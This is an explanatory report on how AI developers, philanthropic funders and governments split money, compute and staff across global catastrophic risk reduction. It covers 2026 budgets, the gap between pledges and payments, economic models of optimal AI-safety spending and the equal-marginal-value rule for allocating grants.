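# Dividing the resources of AI developers, funders and governments across global catastrophic risk reduction

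## The budgets and the choices they face

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to people on a worldwide scale, such as an engineered pandemic that kills several hundred million people before societies slowly recover. An existential risk is the most severe kind, a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Loss of control over AI would count if machines took over the decisions that shape the future and people never regained control of them. The distinction depends on whether humanity can recover rather than on the size of the initial harm, so the same type of hazard may or may not be existential. A severe enough pandemic could cause extinction, for example, and people might contain an AI disaster.

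AI developers, philanthropic funders and governments all spend money on reducing these risks. The philanthropic sums were small until recently. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) is a grantmaker funded mainly by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the training of new people in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. As of September 2026, it expected to commit more than $1 billion that year. Its separately counted biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million in roughly the first eight months of 2026.

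### Money, compute, staff and time

These organisations divide compute, skilled staff and calendar time as well as money. Compute is processing time on the specialised chips that train and run AI models, and safety researchers need it for their experiments. Skilled staff include researchers, security engineers and the grantmakers who judge proposals. Calendar time is the months that hiring, construction and research take regardless of budget.

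Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, shows how hard it can be to turn money into compute. In October 2026 the company published its S-1, the prospectus a US firm files before selling shares to the public. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as showing that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. Only two companies outside banking, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, held more cash at the end of June, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). Yet Anthropic told investors that customers consistently wanted more compute than it had, and it linked its improving revenue per dollar of compute to capacity it had bought 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

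In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic secured $5 billion of computing capacity through short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than multiyear ones. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) identifies that purchase as a main cause of the quarter's loss. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) had already argued in August that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute. So if a manager wants to double a safety team's compute next month, the chips must come from another team or from customers, or the company must pay the premium for short notice.

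Grantmakers are short of staff time, which Coefficient Giving names as the main thing that keeps it from doing more. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of the field's funders kept by the grantmaking platform Manifund, estimates that about 75 Coefficient staff work on AI safety, which comes to some $13 million of planned grants per person. Faster approval helps only up to a point. Coefficient approved an initial $10 million for an institute under the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation, but the institute still has to recruit mathematicians. Coefficient holds that organisations need time to hire and plan, and that money now is therefore worth more to them than money in two years.

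Some donors give compute instead of money. In October 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA committed compute that it valued at $250 million, over five years, to British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

### What the resources buy

The work falls into seven broad kinds.

- Technical AI safety is research on making AI systems behave as people intend, and on detecting and containing them when they do not. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, supports Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research.
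- Information security keeps thieves away from a model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which amount to the model itself) and keeps AI agents inside the environments where developers test them.
- Policy work develops laws, standards and international agreements, such as liability rules for developers or a system for certifying data centres.
- Training people means courses, fellowships and grants that bring newcomers into the field. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, pays up to $200,000 to someone who switches career to AI safety or biosecurity.
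- Biosecurity, as OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* describes it, covers keeping dangerous materials and expertise from malicious actors, spotting outbreaks early, and supplying protective equipment, cleaner indoor air and medical countermeasures.
- Nuclear risk reduction tries to make nuclear war less likely or less deadly, for instance through arms control and better communication in a crisis.
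- General resilience helps societies survive and recover from a catastrophe whatever its cause, with measures such as food reserves and backup power.

Funders define these categories differently. The OpenAI Foundation's AI resilience programme covers biosecurity, the defence of critical computer systems, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. Very little of that is general resilience in the sense above, and the work on young people mostly concerns harms well short of catastrophe. One funder's total for "AI resilience" and another's for "AI safety" may therefore overlap by only half.

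### Pledges, commitments and payments

Funding announcements also differ in how close the money is to being spent. A pledge is a public promise to spend, usually without named recipients and often without a date. A commitment is a decision to fund a particular recipient, made by approving an amount or signing an agreement. A payment is money that has left the funder's account. Funders use the first two terms loosely, and many call a pledge a commitment.

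The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company OpenAI, had assets worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times report excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Almost all of that is equity in OpenAI and rights to more of it; the foundation had begun the year with about $14 million. In October 2025 it promised $25 billion for curing diseases and AI resilience but gave no time frame, as WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) notes. In March 2026 its chair, Taylor, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expected to invest at least $1 billion across all its programmes over the next year.

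Both are pledges. Inside Philanthropy, as cited by Manifund, reported that by late September 2026 the foundation had announced seven commitments worth $815 million, approved more than $750 million in grant agreements and paid out nearly $200 million. The $1 billion goal counts approved agreements, so the foundation can meet it while much of the money is still unpaid. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report from early December, puts approvals at $1 billion over eight months and payments at several hundred million dollars. The $25 billion figure is somewhere between 25 and 125 times the amount paid out.

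A funder may also decide not to pay money it has committed. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grants for a few wealthy donors, withdrew a recommendation to one researcher in October 2026 over his public statements. An earlier grant had already gone out, but the donors declined to pay the rest. More often, the payment comes later. Coefficient's grantmakers recommended more than $70 million for the research group Redwood Research over two years and $68 million for Epoch AI over three, so part of what Coefficient commits in 2026 will pay for work in 2028 or 2029.

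Developers' compute contracts are much harder to back out of than a grantmaker's announcement. According to a Reuters report cited in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026), Anthropic expected in an earlier, confidential prospectus to spend at least $518 billion over a decade, about 80% of which was non-cancellable or payable whether or not it used the capacity. MarketWatch later calculated a total of up to $807 billion by adding potential spending to firm obligations, and Asianet Newsable reports nearly $900 billion through 2045 from the amended filing. These totals come from different dates and counting methods, so the gap between them doesn't measure growth.

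### The main budgets in late 2026

The table marks each figure as planned, committed or paid. "Planned" covers pledges, targets and outside estimates. The last two rows show, for scale, the compute spending of Anthropic (Epoch AI, *Leading AI companies*) and OpenAI (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI chip users explorer*, 2026).

| Budget | Amount | Status | What it covers | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
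| Coefficient Giving | Over $1bn in 2026 | Planned (part already committed) | Technical AI safety, security, training people | Coefficient Giving, September 2026 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $1bn over eight months | Committed | All programmes, including disease research | 凤凰网, December 2026 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Several hundred million dollars | Paid | All programmes | 凤凰网, December 2026 |
| OpenAI Foundation | About $250m in 2026 | Planned (outside estimate) | AI safety only | Manifund, November 2026 |
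| Longview Philanthropy | $200m in 2026 | Planned | AI safety; mostly other donors' money | Manifund, November 2026 |
| Macroscopic | Up to $100m in 2026 | Planned | All its causes, including animal welfare | Manifund, November 2026 |
| Astralis Foundation | About $100m in 2026 | Planned | AI safety and governance, mainly in Asia and Europe | Manifund, November 2026 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $64m in 2026 | Committed | Mostly existential risk from AI | Manifund, November 2026 |
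| UK AI Security Institute | Over £27m, no annual figure | Committed | The Alignment Project, a pooled research fund | Manifund, November 2026 |
| Anthropic | Nearly $10bn in the third quarter of 2026 | Paid | Compute and infrastructure for all uses | Epoch AI, November 2026 |
| OpenAI | About $50bn in 2026 | Planned (Epoch AI writes "committed") | Compute for all uses | Epoch AI, September 2026 |

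Several figures in the table are less certain than they look. Longview, which mainly advises rich donors on where to give, took down the page with its $200 million target and later said only that 2026 would be "substantially bigger" than 2025. Astralis, a pooled fund with more than a dozen donors, had "mobilized" over $60 million by August, but that may include money it had raised and not yet granted. The British figure covers one research fund, not the budget of the institute, a government body that also tests AI models. OpenAI's figure may already be too low, because CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) reports that the company's spending surged in the second half of the year.

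Public grant lists are also a poor guide to the current year. For the two Coefficient funds that Manifund tracks, the lists showed about $287 million for 2026 and omitted the $160 million for Resolution. Coefficient says it committed $352 million in August alone.

The philanthropic rows add up to roughly $1.7 billion for 2026, including the $250 million estimate for the OpenAI Foundation. Sums like this count some money twice. Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot now makes its own grants, so a list that includes both funders can count the same dollar once when BlueDot receives it and again when BlueDot grants it. Longview's total can overlap with that of any donor who follows its advice. The Alignment Project pools money from Anthropic, OpenAI, private foundations and others, whose own totals may also include those contributions. Manifund expects that double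 counting does not change the overall picture, and that seems right for the small regranters, since BlueDot's expected grants for 2026 are about $11 million. Published figures don't show how large the overlap is at Longview.

Funders in separate rows can also depend on the same person. Moskovitz is a main source of Coefficient's money, gave $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round, and put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons, a newer fund on the same model. These may well be separate dollars, so adding them up may not count any money twice, but all three budgets would shrink if he changed his mind about AI risk.

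Even at face value, $1.7 billion is about what Anthropic spent on compute every sixteen days in the third quarter of 2026. The comparison is rough because, of the $8.95 billion that Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of the year, $2.38 billion went to serving paying customers, as Tom's Hardware reports, and part of the rest went to safety research. Still, a small change in how one developer divides its chips could move more resources than most of the funders in the table control.

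Whoever holds one of these budgets has five things to decide:

1. How much should go to reducing catastrophic risk at all, when the same money could treat disease or train a better model?
2. On what should it go: which risks, and which of the seven kinds of work?
3. To whom should it go, given that a few large organisations can absorb tens of millions of dollars each and many small ones cannot?
4. When should it go, if organisations take years to grow and a foundation's shares may gain or lose value in the meantime?
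5. At whose expense should it come: donors, taxpayers, shareholders, customers, or the researchers down the corridor who wanted the same chips?

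## How much to spend in total

Governments put a monetary value on small reductions in the risk of death when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The main economic arguments about the total budget for catastrophic risk apply the same method to far larger dangers. The resulting estimates range from about 0.1% of US GDP a year to most of what the world consumes. Much of the gap comes from different assumptions about what money can buy and whose lives to count.

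### The value of a statistical life

The value of a statistical life is the amount people will pay for small cuts in their risk of death, scaled up to one death avoided. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. This isn't the amount a person would pay to escape certain death, since few people have $10 million.

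Economists estimate the value of a statistical life by surveying people or by observing their choices, such as how much extra pay they demand for dangerous work. US agencies rely mainly on wage data and European agencies on surveys, according to Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025). In 2021 the US Department of Transportation used a value of $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

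### Jones's argument

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, applies this method to AI. The argument of Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, has five steps:

1. US policymakers value a life at about $10 million.
2. Advanced AI has about a 1% chance of killing everyone in the next decade or two. Jones chose a low number on purpose. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.
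3. To remove a 1% risk of death, an American would therefore pay 1% of $10 million, or $100,000. GDP per person is about $85,000 a year.
4. That payment protects some 40 remaining years of life, so people can spread it over the years before the danger arrives. Over 10 to 20 years it comes to 5–10% of income a year.
5. Spending removes only part of the risk, so the sum has to shrink according to how well the spending works.

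For a quick lower bound, Jones assumes that a 1% increase in spending reduces the risk by at least 0.01% of its size. He multiplies the ratio of those percentages, 0.01, by the 1% risk and by 180, the value of a life ($10 million) in years of average consumption. The result is 1.8% of GDP, with no value placed on future generations.

His full model has one representative person, who divides income between consumption and safety during a single dangerous period. At the end of the period, extinction either happens or doesn't. Four numbers describe the danger, with these baseline values:

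- the initial risk δ, if nobody spends anything: 1%
- the share φ of that risk that money could ever remove: one half
- the effectiveness ξ, meaning the fraction of the removable risk that one full year's GDP would eliminate: one half
- the length T of the dangerous period: 10 years

If society spends a share s of GDP every year, the risk that remains is

δ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^(s × T)]

In the baseline case, spending another year's worth of GDP halves the remaining removable risk. The best share of GDP to spend each year, s, is the one at which another dollar of consumption is worth as much as the safety it would buy. Jones calculates that this share is 15.8%, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. He then changes one assumption at a time.

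| Change from Jones's baseline | Best spending (% of GDP a year) | Risk left (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8 | 0.67 |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39 |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20 |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9 | 0.93 |
| 80% of the risk is removable | 20.8 | 0.39 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 | 0.57 |
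| Dangerous period of 5 years | 16.9 | 0.78 |
| Dangerous period of 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78 |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 | 0.56 |

The best total budget is smaller if spending is either more or less effective. If spending reduces risk only a little, there is less reason to spend, and if it reduces risk a lot, society can stop spending sooner.

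Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random. The initial risk ranged from 0 to 2%, for instance, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. When he let the initial risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% of GDP and the share of runs with zero optimal spending fell to 12.8%.

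In each run, Jones finds the best budget for someone who knows the true values. A government has to choose before it knows them, so the 8.1% average isn't a budget recommendation. The best budget is zero in a third of the runs, but that doesn't justify spending nothing, because a government can't tell whether it is in one of those runs.

### When the best budget is zero

Jones gives a simple test for whether to spend at all. Let W be the most that people would pay to get rid of all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. The best budget is zero if

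ξ × T × W < 1

To find W, he starts with a 40-year-old whose life is worth $10 million. When the danger arrives ten years later, that person has 30 years left instead of 40, so the value falls to $7.5 million. With discounting, that is about 120 years of consumption. Avoiding a 1% risk of losing it is worth 1.2 years of GDP, and half of the risk is removable, so W is 0.6. Multiplying W by an effectiveness of one half and a period of ten years gives 3, which is above 1, so some spending is worthwhile. If the removable share or the effectiveness were five times smaller, the product would be 0.6 and the best budget would be zero. The best budget would also be zero if the initial risk were 0.1%, because the product would be 0.3.

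The baseline budget of 15.8% of GDP for ten years is hard to reconcile with the $10 million value per life it starts from. It would cost each American about $134,000 at the current GDP per person, while reducing their risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at that value.

The cause appears to be a mismatch in the units of time, at least in the March 2025 version of the paper. Jones's test multiplies the benefit by ten years but not the cost. Spending one year's GDP removes half of the removable risk, a reduction worth 0.3 of a year's GDP. The cost is more than three times the benefit, and repeating the spending for ten years doesn't improve that ratio. If both cover the same period, even the first dollar at the baseline buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety, so the best budget is zero.

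This correction doesn't refute the argument, but it makes the answer depend much more on the inputs. With the other values unchanged, spending is worthwhile only if the initial risk is above about 2.4%. At 5%, the lower of the survey medians, the corrected model gives a best budget of about 8% of GDP a year. The quick lower bound of 1.8% becomes a total for the whole period, or 0.18% of GDP a year for ten years. The simulations appear to use the same formula, so correcting them would give a best budget of zero in more than a third of runs.

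### Growiec and Prettner's larger figure

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner (2026) calculate what share of consumption a benevolent planner would give up every year, forever, to be certain of a good outcome from advanced AI. They consider an AI that can do every economically valuable job better than people and that takes over society's main decisions. If its goals match human interests and stay that way, the economy grows very fast forever, which they call "cornucopia". If not, people die out, either at once or later.

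Their result for a 1% risk combines two dangers: a 1% chance that the AI's goals are wrong from the start and everyone dies immediately, and a 1% chance that they go wrong later and everyone dies after fifty years. To avoid both, the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year. The share ranges from 12%, for an impatient planner who expects 5% growth, to 98%, for a very patient one who expects 40%. With 3% discounting and 30% growth, it is about 25%, and their formula gives about 19% for the immediate danger alone. For a 10% chance of immediate extinction, the share is 87.5%.

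These numbers are higher than Jones's partly because they measure the most the planner would pay for complete and guaranteed safety, while Jones asks how much is worth spending when money removes only part of the risk. A planner might be willing to give up a quarter of all consumption for guaranteed safety and still be right to spend nothing, if no available spending would reduce the risk. Growiec and Prettner conclude that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal", but that conclusion also requires safety work to be effective enough to justify its price.

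The two papers also differ in what people stand to lose. In Jones's baseline, the loss is the rest of one American's life at roughly today's income. In Growiec and Prettner's, it is an endless future of rapid growth, so people not yet born count heavily. Growiec and Prettner's published figures also imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the amount at which life would be no better than death. Even without growth, that makes a year of life worth almost 11 years of consumption, compared with about four and a half for Jones.

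Growiec and Prettner call their figures a lower bound because the planner they assume is less averse to risk than most studies find real people to be. A somewhat more cautious planner would give up almost everything, or would refuse to build the AI unless the immediate risk was below 0.28%. They also warn that nobody has established whether people's preferences about ordinary economic risk apply to risks to humanity's survival.

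### The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley first ask whether programmes that a government could fund would pass the usual cost-benefit test. They count only events that kill at least 5 billion people, a much narrower class than global catastrophic risk. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next century, which are a 10% chance of catastrophe from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from full-scale nuclear war. Together these give about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade if the risk is constant. At least five people in nine would die in such an event, so the average American has about a 1% chance of being killed by one in the next decade, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

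Their list of programmes costs about $320 billion over ten years, which they round up to $400 billion. Most of it is for biology:

- $176 billion for pandemic preparedness, based on a Biden administration budget request
- $122 billion for a network that watches wastewater and waterways for unfamiliar pathogens
- up to $10 billion for reducing nuclear risk
- up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance

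"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" assumes that its whole package of measures would cut the chance of a global catastrophe this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. This would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest value in the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.

Cost-benefit analysis then discounts future benefits, counting a benefit for less the later it arrives. Shulman and Thornley use 7% a year, the highest rate in the federal guidance they cite (from a 2008 article). They also assume that the government pays the full cost at the start of the decade and that the added safety comes only at the end. These assumptions reduce the benefit to $646 billion, which still exceeds the cost. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans alive today, so the package would pass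 even if the analysis counted only them.

They regard these inputs as deliberately harsh. With a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, lives valued at $11.8 million each and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost. On the harsh inputs, the package's benefits to Americans now alive match its cost if it cuts the risk by just under 0.08 percentage points, so the case has some room for error, but not much.

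The package costs about $40 billion a year, or 0.13% of US GDP. That is close to the corrected version of Jones's quick estimate and far below his simulated average. At most $1 billion a year of the package is for AI safety. Shulman and Thornley estimated that the world was spending under $100 million a year on catastrophic AI risk when they wrote. Most of the roughly $1.7 billion in philanthropic budgets for 2026 is for AI safety, so private donors have already passed the amount that Shulman and Thornley ask the US government to spend on AI. The biological part of the list remains largely unfunded.

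### What future generations would add

At the usual discount rates, people in the distant future count for very little. A life saved a century from now counts for about a nineteenth of a life saved today at 3% a year, and for less than an eight-hundredth at 7%. Longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, gives them much more weight. On one common version, the greatest loss from human extinction would be all the people who never get to live.

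Jones's estimate of optimal spending rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP when he adds just one future generation the size of the present one and counts each of its lives as worth twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old. Many longtermists expect trillions of future people, in which case almost any sacrifice today could be worth making for a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction.

Shulman and Thornley think governments should not act on longtermism alone, although they want longtermists to argue for their view in public. Acting on longtermism alone could mean paying researchers to stay away from slightly dangerous technologies, or building sealed colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation. Governments would have to raise taxes and cut medical care and pensions to pay for this. Most citizens don't care about future generations that much, so a democratic government that tried it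 would lose their support. Shulman and Thornley also see a moral reason to respect what fellow citizens want. And people may shut longtermists out of policy altogether if they suspect them of planning to go further once in power.

They argue that little would be lost by funding only what ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies, because the best ways to prevent extinction also save many lives in the near term, and later measures reduce risk by less than earlier ones. Suppose, for example, that there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread and, if it does, a 10% chance that it destroys civilisation, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research could halve the first chance, and better monitoring could halve the second. Whichever comes first cuts the total risk from 1% to 0.5%, but the other then cuts it only from 0.5% to 0.25%.

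The example works because both measures are affordable and act on the same chain of events. It would have little relevance to AI if the only way to greatly reduce the danger were very expensive, such as delaying the technology for many years. In that case, a longtermist government and an ordinary one would make quite different choices.

For projects that mainly help future people, such as refuges where survivors could rebuild, Shulman and Thornley would add whatever citizens are willing to pay out of moral concern. An average of $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion annually. They think this amount could grow, since people's views shift when they think about the long term. In one survey, the share who judged extinction to be uniquely bad, compared with near-extinction, rose from 23% to 50% when the question asked them to consider long-term consequences.

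### Whether the premises hold

Jones opens his paper with Covid-19. The United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in the face of a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3%, and many experts think AI is at least as dangerous. But those two figures alone don't show how much it is worth spending to reduce a given risk. The 0.3% reflects deaths that happened despite the precautions, so the benefit of giving up that output was the additional deaths avoided, which nobody could observe. Many people also stayed at home to protect themselves, whereas someone who pays for AI safety gets only a tiny part of the benefit.

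Jones accepts that the pandemic was short and that nobody has shown 4% to be the right amount. In an interview with Gilson (2026), he replied that, whether or not the amount was right, the episode shows how easily large spending to prevent deaths can be justified. In earlier work, he and two colleagues estimated that Americans would have been willing to pay 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic. His argument from valuing a life at $10 million doesn't depend on the comparison with the pandemic.

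A more serious worry is that the value of a statistical life is estimated from small risks, often around 1 in 10,000, while Jones applies it to a risk a hundred times larger. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid the small risk may not be able to find $100,000 for the large one, and each payment makes the next harder to afford. Jones's model partly allows for this, because consumption becomes more valuable as people give it up. Without that feature, his baseline answer would be about 21% of GDP instead of 15.8%. Shulman and Thornley largely avoid the problem because their package reduces each American's risk by only about 1 in 18,000 a year, close to the risks the original studies measure.

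The usual value might also be too low for catastrophes. Growiec and Prettner point out that humanity can survive individual deaths by having children but can't recover if everyone dies, so people may reasonably fear extinction more than an equal risk of dying alone. Shulman and Thornley note that British and American officials have recommended a higher value for deaths from cancer than for deaths from accidents, because cancer is a worse way to die. They suggest the same reasoning applies to nuclear winter and engineered pandemics. These points support a larger budget, but nobody has measured how much larger.

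The weakest premise is that money buys a known reduction in risk. Jones has no data on effectiveness and tries values from 0 to 99%. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a thousand worlds that fit what we know and to judge whether their programmes would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. They call this a low bar, and it may be, but their estimate is still a guess. It is also far more optimistic than Jones's baseline, in which $400 billion would reduce the risk from AI by less than 0.005 percentage points, about a twentieth of what they expect from the same sum spread over three risks.

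Estimates of the risk itself vary even more. Growiec and Prettner list figures from below 0.01% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun to above 95% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that advanced AI will kill everyone. A group of forecasters with strong track records gave 0.38%. In an earlier survey of AI researchers, the answers varied implausibly with small changes in wording, as Shulman and Thornley acknowledge.

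The evidence is better for pandemics. Covid cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. Lowering the annual chance of one from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year. The biological programmes on Shulman and Thornley's list would cost about $30 billion a year. If they achieved that reduction, they would roughly pay for themselves without preventing anything worse than Covid. There is no comparable record of AI disasters, so any large figure for AI safety spending is more speculative.

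It is also unclear whether the field could use the money. Jones concludes that the optimal amount is at least 1% of US GDP in most cases, which Gilson puts at more than $310 billion a year. This is about 180 times all the philanthropic budgets for 2026 combined. Giving it away would take nearly 24,000 grantmakers if each handled $13 million, as each member of Coefficient Giving's AI safety staff does. Computing power could absorb more of the money, but $310 billion is six times what OpenAI planned to spend on compute for all purposes in 2026, and there are far too few researchers to run the experiments.

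Safety spending doesn't have to take the form of grants. During Covid, the "spending" was mostly economic activity that people gave up. If governments delayed a dangerous AI system, the lost income would also be a cost of safety, and it could reach 1% of GDP without anyone hiring a researcher. Large purchases of protective equipment or vaccines would depend more on factories than on grantmakers. For research, though, 1% of GDP can only be a distant target. In the interview, Jones says he can't name the right number, only that it is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

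## The rule of equal marginal value

A fixed budget does the most good when the last dollar achieves the same in every use. Funders should therefore compare uses by marginal value, the good done by the next dollar, rather than by the average for all dollars spent. Suppose a funder's last $1 million for technical research would be expected to prevent ten deaths and its last $1 million for policy four. Moving $1 million from policy to research would prevent about six more deaths. The funder should keep moving money until the two figures are equal.

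Moving money from policy to research makes their marginal values equal if returns diminish. Funders tend to pick the best projects first, so each further million in an area usually achieves less than the one before. The move therefore lowers the marginal value of research and raises that of policy.

In symbols, let Vᵢ(xᵢ) be the good that total spending of xᵢ does in area i. The best division of the budget satisfies

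Vᵢ′(xᵢ) = λ

for every area that gets a share. Vᵢ′ is the marginal value in that area, and λ is the good that one more dollar of budget would do. If even the first dollar in some area would achieve less than λ, that area should get nothing.

In practice, λ works as a bar that new proposals have to clear. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), the organisation has historically worked this way, trying to equalise marginal returns within its causes and sometimes across them. One attraction is that this requires no grand strategy. Any proposal that clears the bar should get money, which leaves room for applicants who know their field better than the grantmaker does.

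### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

It is often hard to estimate the marginal value of a whole area directly, so funders look for problems that are important, tractable and neglected. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, gives these as the criteria by which Coefficient Giving, which he leads, chose all its causes. With units attached, they become three factors whose product is marginal value:

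- Importance is the good done by solving one percentage point of the problem. If the problem would otherwise kill 1 million people, that is 10,000 lives per point.
- Tractability is how much of the problem a given proportional increase in resources solves. Suppose 1% more money solves 0.02 percentage points.
- Neglectedness is how few resources the problem already receives, measured by the proportional increase that a dollar buys. If others spend $100 million, another $1 million is a 1% increase.

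Multiplying 10,000, 0.02 and 1 gives 200 lives per $1 million, or $5,000 per life. If others spent only $10 million, the same gift would be a 10% increase and would save about 2,000 lives, provided tractability stayed the same.

More generally, let V be the value of solving the whole problem and S(R) the share of it that resources R solve. Marginal value is then

V × [R × S′(R)] × (1/R)

where V is importance, the bracket is tractability and 1/R is neglectedness. The two Rs cancel and leave V × S′(R). Because this is an identity, it can't be wrong, but it only helps if a funder knows more about the three factors than about their product.

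People also disagree about what the factors mean. *Understanding and evaluating EA's cause prioritisation* defends all three against a critic who would treat neglectedness as part of what determines tractability. The critic's version works if tractability means progress per dollar, since a crowded field then counts as less tractable. But someone who rates tractability per dollar and then multiplies by neglectedness counts neglectedness twice. If two problems differ only in that one gets a tenth of the money, the next dollar does ten times as much good there, but the double counting makes it look 100 times as good.

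Another mistake is to pair the importance of a broad problem with the neglectedness of a narrow one. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a hand-built history of the field up to mid-2026, found only $1.04 million of itemised grants for interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. Comparing that sum with the whole risk from AI would be misleading, because interpretability could solve only part of the problem, and the figure leaves out researchers employed by AI developers and the $50 million that investors put into one interpretability company, Goodfire.

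Rating each factor from 1 to 10 and adding the scores can mislead too, because the factors multiply. Adding is correct only if each extra point stands for the same multiple, such as ten times as many lives.

Neglect may also mean that other funders looked at a problem and found little worth doing. If they share a new funder's aims and already follow the marginal rule, a field is small because it has low importance or tractability, and another dollar does no more good there than in other fields. Neglect is better evidence that extra money would do more good there when others stay away for reasons unrelated to impact, such as the beneficiaries living abroad or not yet being born.

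### A worked example

The rule is easiest to apply when returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of resources does the same amount of good. Going from $10 million to $20 million then achieves as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. In *Part 4* of a series of posts, Cotton-Barratt (2015) predicts logarithmic returns in areas made up of many unrelated, one-off problems, including research, lobbying and industrial innovation. His evidence includes data on drug approvals and historical research progress.

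Uncertainty about a single problem can have the same effect. Suppose a problem might take anything from $1 million to about $1 billion to solve, and success is equally likely at each doubling of spending. There are ten doublings, so each brings a 10% chance of success, whether it costs $1 million or $500 million. Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, uses a similar model to define tractability mathematically. In this example, tractability is the 10% chance of success per doubling.

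Suppose area A has a weight of 3 and area B has a weight of 1, where weight is importance multiplied by tractability. If the two are equally tractable, A is three times as important. Other funders already spend $100 million on A and $10 million on B, and a new funder has $50 million to spend. Total spending of x in an area with weight w does w × ln(x) of good, so the marginal value is w/x.

1. Before the newcomer gives anything, the marginal value is 3/100 = 0.03 in A and 1/10 = 0.10 in B. The first dollar does more than three times as much good in B.
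2. The newcomer gives only to B until the marginal value there has also fallen to 0.03. B then has $33.3 million in total, $23.3 million of it from the newcomer.
3. To keep the two marginal values equal from there on, A needs three dollars for every dollar that goes to B. The remaining $26.7 million splits into $20 million for A and $6.7 million for B.
4. The totals are now $120 million and $40 million, and the marginal value is 0.025 in both.

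The newcomer does the most good by giving $20 million of the $50 million to A and $30 million to B. B gets more of the new money even though it is less important, but A still has three times as much as B in total.

| Newcomer's gift to A | Newcomer's gift to B | Good done (units) |
|---|---|---|
| $20m | $30m | 1.93 |
| $0 | $50m | 1.79 |
| $37.5m (in proportion to weight) | $12.5m | 1.77 |
| $50m | $0 | 1.22 |

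The best split also depends on the size of the budget. A newcomer with less than $23.3 million should give all of it to B, and one with more than $70 million should give most of it to A.

The result depends heavily on how fast returns diminish. Suppose marginal value falls only with the square root of total spending x, so that it is 3/√x in A and 1/√x in B. The best totals are $144 million for A and $16 million for B, so the newcomer should give A $44 million and B $6 million. So a funder who knows only that one area is more important and the other more neglected can't tell which should get most of the money.

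### When the first dollars achieve little

In *A cause can be too neglected*, saulius counts neglect as a disadvantage as well as an advantage, because starting work on a new cause has set-up costs. For example, the first people to work on it have no earlier research to build on. If neglect were always an advantage, the best choice would be a problem that nobody works on, since the first dollar would be an infinite proportional increase. saulius once reasoned roughly this way about the welfare of baitfish and of rodents fed to pet snakes.

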